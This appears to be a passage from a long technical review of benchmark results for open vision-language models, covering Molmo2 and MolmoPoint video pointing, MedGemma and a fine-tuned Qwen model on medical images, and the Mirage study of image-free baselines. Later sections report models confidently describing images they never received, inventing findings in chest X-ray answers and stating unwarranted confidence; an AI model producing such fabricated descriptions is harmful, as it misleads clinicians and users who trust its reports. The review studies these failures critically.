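| Video pointing, F1 | 38.4 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Molmo2-Track, J&F | 56.2 | 44.6 | 47.9 | 23.5 | 28.7 |
| Molmo2-Track, F1 for points | 57.1 | 32.2 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 18.0 |
| ReasonVOS tracking, J&F | 65.8 | 52.6 | 44.0 | 24.7 | 24.9 |
| Molmo2-VideoCount, exact | 35.5 | 37.1 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 29.6 |
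| BURST-VideoCount, exact | 60.8 | 44.0 | 41.6 | 43.1 | 42.0 |
| Short videos, average | 69.9 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 73.1 | 65.3 |
| Long videos, average | 64.1 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 76.3 | 63.5 |
| Human preference, Elo | 1057 | 1082 | 1096 | 1031 | 1054 |

The paper's abstract lists Gemini 3 Pro's tracking score as 41.1, but its results table lists 44.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher still, so Molmo2-8B leads the best closed model tested by 8.3 points, about half the lead implied by the abstract.

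### Tests built by Molmo2's developers

Building new tests was reasonable, since few existing ones required models to point to things in video from free-form descriptions. But the developers' idea of a good query, and of where a point belongs, shaped both the training data and the tests. The clips in Molmo2-Track come from five public datasets, all of which also supplied training clips. The biggest gap is in sports footage, where Molmo2-8B has a J&F of 59.8 and Gemini 3 Pro has 23.4. On ordinary footage of people, Gemini 3 Pro is slightly ahead, 44.5 to 43.1.

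Tests made by others give some protection against this, although Molmo2 also trained on data from several of them, including MeViS and Ref-YouTube-VOS. Its list of training datasets does not include ReasonVOS, which requires reasoning about which object a query refers to. Molmo2-8B leads Gemini 3 Pro by 13 points on ReasonVOS, so its advantage in tracking does not depend entirely on the developers' own test.

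Molmo2-8B's lead on BURST-VideoCount is less convincing. It gives the exact number much more often than GPT-5 does, but the two models score 75.0 and 73.7 respectively on a second measure that also accepts near misses. This measure allows an error of one, plus one more for every full twenty objects. Training on BURST examples may have taught Molmo2 which objects the annotators usually included.

### Weak perception or an unfamiliar format

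Clark and colleagues first asked the other models to answer in Molmo2's own format, which the models handled badly. After reading the developers' guides, they asked instead for a timestamp and a box around each target, and used the centre of the box as the point. They gave whole videos to Gemini and Qwen3-VL, and frames to GPT and Claude. They report being "unable to find a formulation that achieved very strong performance".

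The counting results suggest that the closed models detect more than their pointing scores imply. GPT-5 counts as accurately as Molmo2-8B on the developers' test but has a pointing F1 of 4.1. Qwen3-VL-4B gets a quarter of the counts exactly right but scores 0.0 for pointing, which looks more like a failure to produce usable coordinates or times than a failure to detect objects. The comparison is inexact because the pointing test uses harder descriptions and a model can sometimes guess a small number. Clark and colleagues also calculated how many answers their program could parse, which would help distinguish the two explanations, but they don't include this in their results table.

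*MolmoPoint* (Clark, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on PixMo-Points, the same institute's pointing test for still photographs. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 77.8, compared with 85.2 for Molmo2-8B and 31.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro can evidently write accurate coordinates, so its low score on video probably comes more from trouble finding the right moment or combining times with boxes. The GPT models seem to have trouble with coordinates even in still images.

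For tracking, the team again asked closed models for boxes because this substantially improved the models' results. SAM 2 can use a box directly, so the J&F comparison is fairly sound in this respect. The F1 comparison is less fair because it scores the closed models on the centres of their boxes, and the centre of a box around a person with outstretched arms, for example, may fall on the background. Clark and colleagues rejected box centres for this reason when preparing their own training data.

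A user who needs points in video today can rely on the pointing result, because Molmo2 produces them and the closed models tested mostly did not, even with careful prompting. The result is much weaker evidence that Molmo2 perceives video better than those models. On counting, where every model could answer with a number, Gemini 3 Pro leads Molmo2 by 1.6 percentage points, or about nine of the 533 items, so the two are effectively level.

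### Where closed models lead

Molmo2's clearest weakness is long video. Its long-video average is 16 points below that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and slightly below that of Eagle2.5-8B, an open-weight model of similar size. Clark and colleagues blame too few open training videos longer than ten minutes and too little computing power. The model processes at most 384 frames, or about one every nine seconds in an hour-long film. It was trained to point and track only on videos of up to about three minutes. On questions that link distant parts of a video, Gemini 3 Pro also scores higher than the other models compared in *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a separate benchmark.

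People also preferred the answers of several closed models to those of Molmo2-8B. Annotators made more than 105,000 choices between pairs of answers to 501 questions and captioning requests. Molmo2-8B came fifth of 21 models, behind three Gemini models and GPT-5 mini but ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The differences are modest. On the usual Elo scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead of 39 points means people would choose its answer over Molmo2-8B's about 56% of the time. Molmo2 ranked only eighth on captions, partly because it sometimes repeats itself at the end of a long description.

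Nearly every model counts poorly when a video contains many objects. With 25 to 60 targets, Gemini 2.5 Pro counts correctly 13.0% of the time, Molmo2-4B 12.3% and Molmo2-8B 7.0%. Molmo2 sometimes draws a long line of false points across one frame or repeats the same point in every frame. Its developers suggest that training on many tasks at once may contribute to these errors, since versions trained only for pointing or tracking make them less often.

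### From written coordinates to grounding tokens

A model that points by writing coordinates such as "606 490" has to convert the location it has found into numbers, one digit at a time. MolmoPoint, released in March 2026, instead points by selecting one of the image tokens it has already processed.

The model first produces a special token that works like a search query. A small added layer turns this token into a vector *q*, and another turns each image token *i* into a vector *k*ᵢ. Both have 512 numbers, and the model scores every image token by how well the two vectors match:

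$$s_i = \frac{k_i \cdot q}{\sqrt{512}}$$

The model selects the token with the highest score, which in a still image covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels. It then uses a second special token to choose one of the four smaller squares inside it, and a third to choose one of nine positions within that smaller square, which locates the point to within about five pixels. Each point takes three tokens instead of the eight needed for written coordinates. The model can also choose a "no more points" option. Without this option, it produced far too many points nearly three times as often.

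The cleanest test of the format is a tracking experiment in which Clark and colleagues trained models for 5,000 steps each and removed one ingredient at a time:

| Version | F1 for points on Molmo2-Track |
|---|---|
| Grounding tokens and new tracking data | 59.3 |
| Written coordinates and new tracking data | 54.7 |
| Written coordinates, without the new data | 53.8 |

The first two models were trained on the same data, so the format accounts for the 4.6-point difference between them. The additional data accounts for only 0.9 points. Part of a grounding score can therefore depend on the format a model uses to give locations, even when the training examples are identical. The models learned both formats in training, so the experiment doesn't measure how much an unfamiliar format would lower a closed model's score.

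Grounding tokens also did better than written coordinates on computer screenshots. The team fine-tuned Molmo2-8B, which writes coordinates, and MolmoPoint-8B, which uses grounding tokens, on the same synthetic screenshots. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the fine-tuned Molmo2-8B scored 52.3%, and the fine-tuned MolmoPoint-8B, called MolmoPoint-GUI-8B, scored 60.2%. When the team cut each screenshot into more pieces than the models had seen in training, MolmoPoint-GUI-8B rose to 61.1%, while models with written coordinates fell below 10%, apparently because they had learned to translate positions into numbers only for the layouts they knew. This test is less strict than the tracking experiment because the starting models had slightly different training.

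The full MolmoPoint-8B is harder to compare with Molmo2-8B. It scored higher on pointing in photographs (PixMo-Points F1 of 89.2 against 85.2) and on tracking (Molmo2-Track J&F of 62.5 against 56.2), but lower on video pointing (F1 of 36.2 against 38.4). Clark and colleagues say the two models were trained on the same pointing data, but they also reduced the share of pointing examples and added tracking data for MolmoPoint-8B. The model therefore improved on photographs despite the smaller share of pointing examples, which may partly explain its lower score on video pointing.

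To settle the video result, two of the authors compared the models' answers to 470 queries, with the order randomised. They preferred MolmoPoint's answer 188 times and Molmo2's 130 times, and judged the other 152 to be ties. The comparison would be more persuasive if the judges had no stake in the outcome.

### Newer closed models

The *MolmoPoint* paper reuses the earlier scores for closed models in its video tables, so both papers compare Molmo2 with closed models from 2025. It is not yet known whether the closed models of late 2026 still trail on these tests.

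A test by another group suggests that format does not fully explain the difficulty. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026) tests whether models can follow changes in counts, locations and attributes during a video. People answered 90.5% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 44%, only modestly better than guessing based on how common each answer is, and more thinking time did not improve its score.

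## Medical images with MedGemma and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model

Hospitals have good reasons to want a model they can run and adapt themselves. Patient images are private, and rules often forbid sending them to an outside service. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google left OpenAI's o3 out of its tests on one collection of chest X-rays for this reason. A downloaded model also stays the same until its user replaces it, while the maker of a proprietary model can change the model without changing the product's name. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) also cite lower costs, offline use and full control over fine-tuning.

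A paper published in *Nature Medicine* in October 2026 describes Google's MedGemma models. The smaller model has 4 billion parameters and beats much larger models on some medical image tests. Most of these results come from Google, and independent tests have been less favourable.

### How Google trained MedGemma

Google released MedGemma as an open-weight family in 2025, under its own terms of use. Two versions accept images, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, and a third handles only text. All three start from Gemma 3. The two image versions share MedSigLIP, a vision encoder with 400 million parameters that Google also released separately. Google trained them in three stages:

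1. **The encoder.** Google fine-tuned Gemma 3's vision encoder on about 33 million medical images with accompanying text. Small patches of tissue slides made up 32.6 million of these. The rest included chest X-rays, slices from CT and MRI scans, and photographs of skin and retinas. Medical images were only 2% of the training mix, so that the encoder would keep its general abilities.
2. **The language model.** Google then trained the language model to work with the changed encoder. Medical images made up about 12% of this mix, and the model saw them about five times.
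3. **Post-training.** The model learned from a larger model's answers to medical exam questions, including 200,000 synthetic ones. Google then used reinforcement learning on medical images with text, because it generalised better than supervised examples.

In the first two stages, the developers showed the model each type of image less often if it had begun to overfit on that type and twice as often if it was still improving.

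Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* recommends MedGemma for tasks that require written output and MedSigLIP alone for classifying or retrieving images. A hospital can train a simple classifier on MedSigLIP's vectors without training the encoder itself. In Google's tests, this raised the AUC for grading diabetic eye disease from 0.759 to 0.857. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one.

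### Gains over Gemma 3

Sellergren and colleagues report that, on datasets Google had not used for training, MedGemma outperforms Gemma 3 by 15.5 to 18.1 percentage points at classifying chest X-ray findings and by 2.6 to 10 points at answering questions about medical images. The X-ray results are for the 4-billion-parameter models. MedGemma's F1 was 48.1 on CheXpert, compared with 32.6 for Gemma 3, and 50.1 on ChestX-ray14, compared with 32.0.

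The other range appears to be mislabelled. In the paper's results table, 2.6 and 10.0 are the gains on the text-only questions of MedXpertQA, a difficult medical exam. On the exam's image questions, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 points and the 27-billion-parameter model gained 3.2. Medical training therefore helped a lot with recognising common findings but only slightly with harder questions about images.

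Further fine-tuning can produce much larger gains. In the *MedGemma Technical Report*, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's F1 for classifying patches of bowel tissue from 32.8 to 94.5, close to a specialised model's 97.3. Sellergren and colleagues also fine-tuned MedGemma and Gemma 3 on the same three tasks. MedGemma's advantage was most noticeable when they used only 10% of the training images, which would suit a hospital with few labelled examples.

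### Google's comparisons with Gemini

MedGemma can improve on Gemma 3 without matching larger systems. The table shows Google's own comparisons with two generations of Gemini models. The later figures come from the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes an updated 4-billion-parameter model. The chest X-ray rows give F1, the next three give accuracy, and the last two give an F1 based on the words that an answer shares with the reference answer.

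| Test | MedGemma 4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 88.9 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 48.1 | 37.0 | 48.2 | 51.2 |
| Chest X-rays, ChestX-ray14 | 50.1 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 46.9 |
| Tissue patches | 69.8 | 42.7 | 70.0 | 59.1 |
| Retinal photographs | 64.9 | 27.7 | 76.8 | 63.4 |
| Skin photographs | 71.8 | 81.0 | 73.5 | 84.0 |
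| SLAKE questions | 72.3 | 53.1 | 59.8 | 62.8 |
| VQA-RAD questions | 49.9 | 54.2 | 48.1 | 60.9 |

MedGemma 1.5 still leads Gemini 3 Pro on four of the eight tests. But for three of those four (MIMIC-CXR, tissue patches and retinal photographs), Google had trained the model on similar images, in some cases from the same collection. CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 are the only two tests in the table from sources outside the training data. The first MedGemma led Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 11 points on both. MedGemma 1.5 leads Gemini 3 Pro by 1.5 points on one and trails it by 3.0 on the other.

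The gap is much wider on questions that need medical reasoning. On MedXpertQA's text and image questions together, MedGemma 1.5 scores 26.4% and Gemini 3 Pro scores 74.4%.

### Independent comparisons

In *CheXpercept*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether each of 2,100 chest X-rays contained a particular abnormality. Six medical experts had reviewed the images and answers.

| Model | Correct |
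|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 92.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 76.8% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 66.8% |

MedGemma 1.5 4B performed worse than its score suggests. Two thirds of the X-rays contain the abnormality, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 66.7%. Choi and colleagues found that MedGemma answered "yes" almost every time and got nearly all of the 700 X-rays without the abnormality wrong. The X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR, which Google used for training, so unfamiliar images can't explain the result.

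Google's high F1 scores do not rule out a similar bias, because F1 does not count correct "no" answers. A model that always answered "yes" on Choi and colleagues' images would get an F1 of 80. The wording of the question may also have contributed, since Google's developers chose prompts that worked well for MedGemma 1.5 and found that changing them sometimes had a large effect.

Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight, general-purpose model, beat the same-sized MedGemma 27B by 15 points, so a hospital that can run a model this large should test a recent general-purpose one too. But none of the models did well at finer tasks. When Choi and colleagues drew an outline around the abnormality and asked whether the outline needed major correction, even Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 57.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

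*MedQ-Deg* (2026) tests models on medical images of reduced quality. GPT-5 averaged 64.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.2, MedGemma 4B 35.0 and MedGemma 27B 31.4. In *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025), however, a fine-tuned MedGemma 4B beat GPT-4o by 9.3 to 11.8 points on six sets of disease images. The comparison favoured MedGemma, because GPT-4o was an old model by then and had no comparable training on these diseases.

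MedGemma did better at writing X-ray reports. Sellergren and colleagues cite ReXrank, an independent leaderboard, where in February 2026 the 4-billion-parameter model had the highest score on two datasets by one measure. It ranked in the middle on two others.

### Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on SLAKE and VQA-RAD

A hospital or research group can also start from a general-purpose model. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 7,765 questions about X-rays and scans, 5,972 from SLAKE and 1,793 from VQA-RAD. Training took three passes over the data and updated all the model's parameters.

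They trained three main versions. The first learned only from questions and answers. The second also received requests to locate organs, but with the correct boxes shuffled among the images, so it could learn the format of a box but not where anything was. The third received the same requests with the correct boxes in place, and these requests made up about 15% of its training examples.

The table gives the percentage of answers that the scoring program accepted. Closed questions have a yes-or-no or single-word answer, and open questions ask for a description.

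| Model | SLAKE, open | SLAKE, closed | VQA-RAD, open | VQA-RAD, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 37.2 | 64.6 | 38.1 | 66.2 |
| Tuned on answers only | 80.0 | 77.1 | 29.0 | 66.6 |
| Tuned with shuffled boxes | 80.3 | 79.7 | 29.7 | 67.2 |
| Tuned with true boxes | 83.0 | 78.4 | 29.0 | 65.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.6 | 80.1 | 46.5 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8 | 75.1 | 49.0 | 75.0 |
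| Qwen-VL-Max | 51.2 | 66.9 | 41.9 | 70.6 |

On SLAKE, the small model appears to beat the frontier models easily on open questions and match them on closed ones, though its two best scores, 83.0% and 79.7%, come from different versions of the model. The paper gives 47.8% as the best frontier score on open questions, but its own table lists 51.2% for Qwen-VL-Max, a proprietary Alibaba model. The differences between the three tuned versions are probably due to chance, since a second run of the answers-only version scored 83.0% and 80.1%.

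On VQA-RAD, the tuned versions lost 8 to 9 points on open questions and stayed at least 12 points behind GPT-5.5 on closed ones. The researchers attribute the drop on open questions to the model learning SLAKE's style of answering, since more than three quarters of the training examples came from SLAKE. They describe VQA-RAD as outside the training mix, but it supplied 23% of the examples, so the open-question score fell even though the model was trained on that benchmark.

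Scores depend partly on how an answer is worded. The program accepts an open answer if it shares enough words with the reference, allowing for synonyms. It requires half the words for references of up to three words and 30% for longer ones. One VQA-RAD reference answer is "blind-ending loop of bowel arising from the cecum". A model that has learned to reply with a short label could identify the abnormality correctly and still fail. A frontier model can also lose points on SLAKE by describing the right finding in other words.

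The results on closed questions support this explanation. These questions leave little room for differences in phrasing, and on VQA-RAD the tuned versions scored within about a point of the original model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed how the model phrased its VQA-RAD answers more than what it recognised in the images. On SLAKE, accuracy on closed questions rose by 12 to 15 points, so the model also learned something beyond phrasing, although this could include which answers are common in SLAKE.

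Small specialist models have also scored high on SLAKE before. The reported scores for LLaVA-Med, a medical model from 2023, were 83.1% on open questions and 85.3% on closed ones, under a different scoring method.

MedGemma shows a similar trade-off between tests. When Google added new abilities in version 1.5, the model's SLAKE score fell by 12.5 points. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* calls this a minor regression and notes that SLAKE and VQA-RAD score answers by the words they share with a reference answer and have no standard answer format. These criticisms are fair, but they apply equally to the first MedGemma's 19-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on SLAKE.

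### Losing and restoring the ability to locate organs

A doctor can check an answer more easily if the model also marks the part of the image that the answer describes. The researchers tested this ability with 418 requests such as "Locate the liver", using organ boxes from SLAKE. They scored each predicted box by intersection over union (IoU), which measures overlap as the J score does for video tracking.

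| Model | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| Tuned with true boxes | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 0.11 |
| Same box in the centre of every image | 0.10 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.05 |
| Tuned with shuffled boxes | 0.02 |
| Tuned on answers only | No boxes |

After training on answers alone, the model could no longer produce a usable box for any of the 418 requests and instead replied with phrases such as "Left Lung". A second training run gave the same result. The model's SLAKE answer scores improved greatly, so someone who looked only at those would miss this loss. The version with shuffled boxes produced a box every time, but in the wrong places.

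Training on true boxes restored the ability without lowering the answer scores. Almost half of the test images had also appeared in training, so the researchers scored the remaining images separately and still found an IoU of 0.36. This version also learned to leave out the box when a question wasn't about location, and did so for 93% of those questions. Part of its lead over GPT-5.5 comes from having trained on SLAKE's own boxes.

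Google had a similar result with MedGemma. The first 4-billion-parameter model scored an intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.03 for locating structures in chest X-rays. Including bounding boxes from the same dataset in training raised the score to 0.38 in version 1.5, close to the 0.39 scored by the much larger Gemini 3 Pro.

Cropping medical images to the relevant region made the answers less accurate, although it had helped with small icons on computer screens. When the researchers cropped images to the correct organ box for 589 SLAKE questions about anatomy, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the closed questions fell from 84.8% to 66.8%, and the three other models tested also did worse. This is probably because medical questions often depend on the surrounding anatomy, for example to tell left from right, but the researchers did not test this separately.

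### Empty answers from exhausted quotas

The frontier models' scores in this study come from a second set of runs. The researchers found that their first evaluation had recorded empty answers for these models after the researchers' quotas with the providers ran out. They reran the models and confirmed that no empty answers remained.

An error like this can make a small model appear to match a larger one when it doesn't. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly but a fifth of its calls fail at random, a program that marks empty answers as wrong gives it 64%. The error favours the small model because it runs on the researchers' own computers and has no quota to exhaust.

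They found a second fault in the program that read the models' boxes. It accepted coordinates only if they were in brackets, so it discarded up to half of GPT-5.1's boxes in one test. Both faults are easy to miss because the evaluation still finishes and produces a plausible score.

### What clinical use would require

Google says MedGemma is not meant for deployment without clinical fine-tuning, and Sellergren and colleagues call benchmarks only the first step towards showing the model is useful in practice. A high score on X-ray questions doesn't prove that a model used the X-ray, because it can answer some of the questions from the text alone.

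The test closest to clinical work in Google's papers compared MedGemma's X-ray reports with the original reports for 306 cases. One radiologist, who knew which reports came from the model, judged that 81% of the generated reports would lead to the same or a better clinical decision. A stronger study would use several radiologists who did not know the source of each report.

A hospital would also need separate counts of missed and invented findings. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models, not including MedGemma, on 856 chest X-rays. GPT-5.1 invented findings in 54.0% of its answers about X-rays labelled normal, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 89.1%. Across all six models, answers omitted a collapsed lung in 71.2% of the cases where one was present. These rates partly reflect the prompts, one of which asked for possible diagnoses even when the X-ray was normal. GPT-5.1's error rate fell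 to 29.8% when the prompt was a yes-or-no question about one finding.

The models' stated confidence poorly predicted their errors. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was 100% for 89% of its answers, and almost three quarters of those answers contained an error.

Results from one hospital may not apply at another because the patients, equipment and reference labels can differ. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) compared models on three collections of X-rays. In MIMIC-CXR, the reference labels were often uncertain or missing, so the researchers could score only 3,912 of MedGemma's 18,547 statements about findings. In the other two collections, every statement had a definite label. A hospital would therefore need to test the model on its own images, with labels its own radiologists had checked.

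Abnormalities should also be about as common in those images as they are in the clinic. If one X-ray in ten showed the abnormality, a model that always answered "yes" would be right 10% of the time, compared with 67% on Choi and colleagues' test.

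## A text-only model tested on chest X-ray questions

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters and no vision encoder on the practice questions from a large chest X-ray test, with every image removed. The model took first place on the test, and their paper, *Mirage*, reports that it beat the leading multimodal models and human radiologists. A model's score on a visual test with the images withheld is called the *image-free baseline*. When this baseline is high, a small model can match a large one on the test without being as good at reading images.

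### ReXVQA and its human scores

Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) built the test in *ReXVQA* from 160,000 X-ray studies at four US health systems. It has about 696,000 questions, each with four options. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the radiologists' reports, without receiving the X-rays. About 73% ask whether a finding is present or absent, 21% ask for a likely diagnosis, and most of the rest ask where something is.

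Pal and colleagues tested eight models on 41,007 private questions. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 83.2%, followed by Janus-Pro-7B with 66.6%, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 63.3%. On a random sample of about 200 cases, MedGemma scored 83.8%, and three human readers scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. MedGemma therefore answered about 13 more questions correctly than the best reader. In the published version, Pal and colleagues describe the readers as senior radiology residents, who are doctors still training in the specialty.

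People score higher than AI models on other tests. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a 200-case test that scores both the diagnosis and the stated confidence in it. Radiologists got 988.7 of 2,000 points, and the best of 16 AI models got 758.

### Training without the images

Asadi and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which handles only text. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public training questions, about a sixth of the total, using a low-compute method that keeps the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They ran three passes through the questions on a single desktop machine, then evaluated the model on the public and private tests, again without images.

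Using an older base model guards against contamination. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so the model's original training is very unlikely to have included the test questions. Anything the model learned about ReXVQA must have come from the training questions.

Asadi and colleagues report that the model outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The three residents averaged 70.9%, so the model scored at least 78% if the 10% is relative, or at least 81% if it means percentage points. It also ranked above every frontier multimodal model in the comparison, some of which have hundreds of billions of parameters.

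That comparison favours the text-only model because it was trained on 100,000 questions of this kind. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the frontier models read X-rays. Fine-tuning two copies of one VLM on the same questions, one with the X-rays and one without, would better measure what the images contribute.

The text-only model also wrote explanations that described X-rays it had never received. Asadi and colleagues found some of these indistinguishable from the benchmark's own explanations. GPT-4o wrote the benchmark's explanations and questions, although the paper calls the explanations human-written, so the text-only model was imitating another language model. Even so, a fluent description of an X-ray is no evidence that a model used the image.

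### How a question can give away its answer

Here is an invented item in the style of such tests:

*The X-ray shows wires in the breastbone and an enlarged heart. Which other finding is present?*

- A. Small pleural effusions on both sides
- B. A large collapsed right lung
- C. A cavity in the left upper lung
- D. A broken right collarbone

A reader can choose A without seeing the X-ray. Surgeons close the breastbone with wires after heart surgery, and patients with heart disease often have pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs). Effusions are also far more common in X-ray reports than the other three findings. The phrases "small" and "on both sides" sound like they come from a real report, while the other options sound made up for the question.

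None of these clues is certain, but they can still raise a model's score above chance. If A were correct in 60% of the questions with similar clues, choosing A every time on those questions would score 60%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Fine-tuning on 100,000 questions lets a model learn thousands of such patterns, including ones that no person would notice.

The scores of models that did receive the images suggest that some question types are easier to guess. Phi-3.5, a small VLM from Microsoft, correctly answered 36.4% of the questions about findings that were present and 79.5% of those about findings that were absent. A model that so often fails to recognise a finding seems unlikely to be that good at recognising its absence. Radiologists' reports repeatedly list the same few absent findings, so the wording may well have helped.

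Ambiguous questions could widen the gap between people and a trained model. In an early review, Pal and colleagues found that 10.8% of sampled questions had more than one valid answer. A radiologist might pick a valid answer that is scored as wrong, while a model trained on the benchmark could learn which one GPT-4o tends to choose. The team then changed how it generated questions and found only two errors in a later set of 300, so ambiguity probably explains little of the gap.

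### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues call it a *mirage* when a model describes an image it never received. They sent several frontier models 200 questions about missing images, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave the number on a Texas licence plate. An evaluation harness that failed to attach the images could therefore still produce believable results.

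To measure how much of a benchmark score survives without images, they define the mirage score:

$$\text{Mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

MicroVQA, for example, is a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% correctly with them. Its mirage score is 43.8/61.5, or 71%.

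Asadi and colleagues found that the average mirage score for a benchmark ranged from 60% to 99% across six benchmarks and four frontier models, with the highest scores on medical tests. They suggest this is because expert-level visual questions are hard to write, and because medical answers depend heavily on how common each condition is, which a model can learn from text.

The format of the questions may be another reason. The mirage score doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing, and all 430 questions taken from the medical benchmark VQA-RAD have a yes-or-no answer. A model that scored 70% with the images could get 50% without them by guessing, which would give it a mirage score of 71%. Guessing among MicroVQA's five options would get 20%, and subtracting that from GPT-5.1's accuracies with and without the images lowers its mirage score from 71% to 57%.

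The table shows results for three models on the three benchmarks for which Asadi and colleagues published full counts. MedXpertQA here means the medical exam's image questions, and MMMU-Pro covers college subjects. The last column gives accuracy, with images, on the questions that remained after the researchers cleaned each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | After cleaning |
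|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 67.1% |
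| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 72.8% |

These counts don't match everything in the paper. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding images. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them, and its MedXpertQA results show the same pattern. The counts may come from a separate run. By these counts, the two medical benchmarks also have about the same average mirage score as MMMU-Pro, so the high medical figures may come mostly from VQA-RAD.

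MMMU-Pro's developers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer, yet these three models still got 45% to 50% of the remaining questions right without the images.

The baseline also depends on whether testers tell the model that the image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 this and asked it to guess, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they gave no warning. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects. Benchmark developers who use the warning to find guessable questions will therefore miss some of them.

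### Cleaning the benchmarks

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. Testers first run all the models they want to compare on the questions without the images. They then delete each question that at least one model got right, and retest all the models with images on the remaining questions. They can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's practice questions, if there are any, and delete the test questions it answers correctly.

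Cleaning removed about three quarters of each benchmark. MicroVQA shrank from 1,042 questions to 240, MedXpertQA from 2,000 to 514 and MMMU-Pro from 1,730 to 428.

Luck accounts for a good part of this. If three models guessed at random on a benchmark with four options and no clues, the chance that all three missed a given question would be 0.75³, or 42%, so cleaning would delete the other 58%. With five options, it would delete 49%. The share of questions that give away their answers must therefore be well below three quarters.

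The second- and third-place models swapped places on two of the three benchmarks, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all of them. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved ahead of GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions. The cleaned scores depend on which models were included, so they cannot be compared with scores from elsewhere.

### Whether a model uses the image it receives

A high image-free baseline shows that the test can be passed without the images, but not that a particular model ignored them. A model that can guess an answer from the text may still check it against the image. Asadi and colleagues make the same point.

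The cleaned benchmarks offer some evidence of whether a model uses the images, because cleaning deletes every question the model can answer without them. A model that gave the same answers with and without images would score zero. GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% on the cleaned MMMU-Pro, so the images clearly helped it there, even though it could answer almost half of the original test without them. On the cleaned MicroVQA it scored only 15.4%, which is worse than random guessing. Many of the remaining questions are worded in a way that suggests a wrong answer, and the images rarely led the model to the right one.

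Because the text-only model succeeded, MedGemma's 83.2% on ReXVQA can't show that it reads X-rays better than residents or Gemini 1.5 Pro do. MedGemma may still have used the X-rays for many of its answers. Testing it again without them would give its own baseline, which is more relevant than a baseline from a different model trained on the benchmark.

### Looking for signs inside the models

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for this behaviour inside two open models that were given the images, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They had GPT-4o-mini reword each benchmark question four times, and ran every version with and without its image. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it needed an image when it didn't have one.

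They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the image and text. Many training pairs came from rewordings of one question about one image, so the probes could not infer the label from the topic in those pairs. Across the three benchmarks combined, the probes were right 72% of the time for the Ovis model and 61% for the Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the answers was right 65% of the time for Ovis and 52% for Qwen. The activations therefore seem to carry some information that the wording doesn't, though not much.

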